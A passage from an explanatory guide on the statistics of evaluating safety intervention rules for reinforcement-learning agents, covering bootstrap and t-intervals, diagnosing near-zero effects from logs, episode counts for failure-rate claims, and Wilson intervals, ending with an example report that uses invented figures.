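Fewer runs per task are enough when scores are combined across many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for scores combined across 26 games were reliable with as few as ten runs per game. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many of the games even 30 were too few.

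Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic. They tested eight algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The tasks run quickly, so the researchers could train each algorithm about 334,000 times per task and treat the results as the true values. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several seed counts and measured how often the bootstrap intervals missed those values. The intervals became reliable at about 10, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm and task, depending on how the tasks were weighted. They advise against relying on the intervals with fewer than 100 seeds.

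Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time, so each interval had to reach much further into the tails, where the bootstrap is weakest. That standard is stricter than most experiments need, including a comparison of one rule with no rule, and may partly explain why their findings differ from those of Agarwal and colleagues. Jordan and colleagues also tried intervals based on the t-distribution, like those in the five-run example, and found them significantly wider.

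*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also supports using t-intervals for small samples. With ten observations, they contained the true mean more often than three kinds of bootstrap interval, though the differences mostly disappeared in larger samples. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, bootstrapped results from three seeds and described its intervals as only approximate. It treated the consistent direction of its results across all nine combinations of seed and environment as stronger evidence.

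With one task and five runs per condition, a t-interval is therefore the safer choice. It can still mislead if scores fall into two groups, so researchers should also publish the score of every run.

### Why the true effect might be small

If a larger experiment does show that the difference is small, the scores won't explain why. Jordan and colleagues make this criticism of benchmarks in general, and recommend experiments designed to show how an algorithm works. With an intervention rule, the training and test logs can often distinguish between five explanations:

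| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| The rule seldom fired | A very low intervention rate throughout training |
| The replacements were no better | Almost the same score whether or not the veto happened |
| False alarms cancelled the gains | Some vetoes with large gains and others with losses |
| The agent learned the same behaviour anyway | Fewer interventions over time, and similar final policies |
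| The score was at its ceiling | Most episodes at or near the maximum in both conditions |

**The rule seldom fired.** If a rule is applied only after an agent has finished training, the intervention rate can support a much stronger conclusion about the rule's effect than the average scores can. For example, if the rule fires once every ten episodes and no veto can gain or lose more than 20 points, the rule can change the average return by at most 2 points. Showing this requires no further training runs. The limit doesn't apply to a rule used during training.

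If researchers replay vetoed moments with and without the veto and the differences in outcome cluster around zero, the replacement actions were no better than the agent's own. The rule may have fired too late, in which case the log will contain many crashes shortly after a veto.

**False alarms cancelled the gains.** The same replays can reveal this even when their average is zero. Suppose 10 of 100 vetoes each gain 18 points and the other 90 each lose 2, so the total gains and losses are both 180 points. As in the earlier break-even example, a stricter threshold might keep most of the gains and remove many of the losses, so this null result could lead to a useful rule.

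A near-zero difference may mean that the agent learned the same behaviour without the rule. In that case, the learning curves start apart and then meet, as they nearly did in Abel and colleagues' Catcher experiment. To check, the researcher can give the final agents from both conditions the same states and measure how often they choose the same action. Agents from the same condition will also disagree sometimes, so their rate of agreement is the right baseline. If the policies match, the rule may still have been worthwhile for preventing accidents during training.

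When both conditions reach the maximum score, a harder version of the task could reveal a difference. Scores of zero in both conditions can also hide an effect, as when the robot agents scored zero both without takeovers and with only the steering program.

Opposite effects in different runs can also average out to zero. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. If the curves with and without the rule cross, the rule may be helping the weakest agents and hurting the best ones, even though the averages are equal.

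### Equal scores can hide fewer failures

A rule can prevent most of an agent's serious failures without noticeably changing its average return. Suppose a crash lowers an episode's return by 100 points and the rule cuts the crash rate from 1 percent of episodes to 0.1 percent. The average return would then rise by only 0.9 points. If returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, detecting that increase would take about 31,000 runs per condition.

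Researchers should therefore count failures separately from reward. In Prakash and colleagues' gridworlds, the classifier prevented most of the hybrid agent's catastrophes without changing its final reward. *CRAX* reports reward and safety cost separately for the same reason, and labels a policy safe only if its average cost per episode stays below a fixed limit.

The interquartile mean can hide rare failures because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Suppose 18 of 20 unassisted agents score 50 and the other two fail and score 0, while all 20 assisted agents score 50. The ordinary means are 45 and 50, but both interquartile means are 50. Jordan and colleagues recommend a measure that includes the lowest scores when reliability matters.

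### How many episodes does a safety claim need?

If an agent fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance of no failures in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/N. After N episodes without a failure, a researcher can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. One failure in those N episodes raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

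| Claimed failure rate | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Showing that a rule reduced failures requires enough failures to compare. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent with 80 percent power takes roughly 1,100 test episodes for each of two trained agents. Over those episodes, one agent would crash about 11 times and the other about once. An exact test would need somewhat more episodes.

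Common formulas for confidence intervals break down when there are few failures. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, uses the observed failure rate p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

If the agent never fails in the runs, the interval has zero width, as if the researcher knew for certain that it never will. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested the formula on success rates modelled on those of AI agents that operate computers. With three attempts per task, the interval contained the true rate only 25 percent of the time. The Wilson interval, an alternative, contained it about 95 percent of the time.

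The bootstrap has the same weakness, because resampling a set with no failures can never produce a failure. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the basic bootstrap as erratic as the Wald interval for proportions. Its preferred bootstrap method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

All these episode counts apply to particular agents, so a researcher who wants to claim that a training method rarely produces a dangerous agent has to count agents. Corazza and colleagues calculated that if none of 50 training runs produces a certain behaviour in most of its test episodes, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the chance that a new run will do so is 0 to 7.1 percent. With five runs, the upper limit is 43 percent. Five safe agents are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe, even if each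 has completed thousands of episodes without a failure.

### Reporting a near-null result

Here is how a researcher could report the five-run experiment, with invented figures for the logs and crashes:

> We trained five agents with a hand-written braking rule and five without it, then tested all ten with the rule off. Agents trained with the rule averaged 205 points and the others averaged 200, a difference of 5 (95% confidence interval −53 to 63). Before training, we chose 20 points as the smallest difference that would affect our decision to use the rule. The 90% interval, −42 to 52, extends beyond that margin in both directions, so we can't conclude that the rule changes the score or that its effect is negligible. The rule changed 2% of the agents' actions early in training and 0.1% by the end. Braking gained an average of 0.3 points across 200 replayed vetoes, with large gains in some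 and small losses in most. Over 1,000 test drives per condition, agents trained with the rule never crashed and the others crashed four times, which is too few to show a difference. If the true standard deviation between runs is 40 points, showing equivalence would take about 70 runs per condition.
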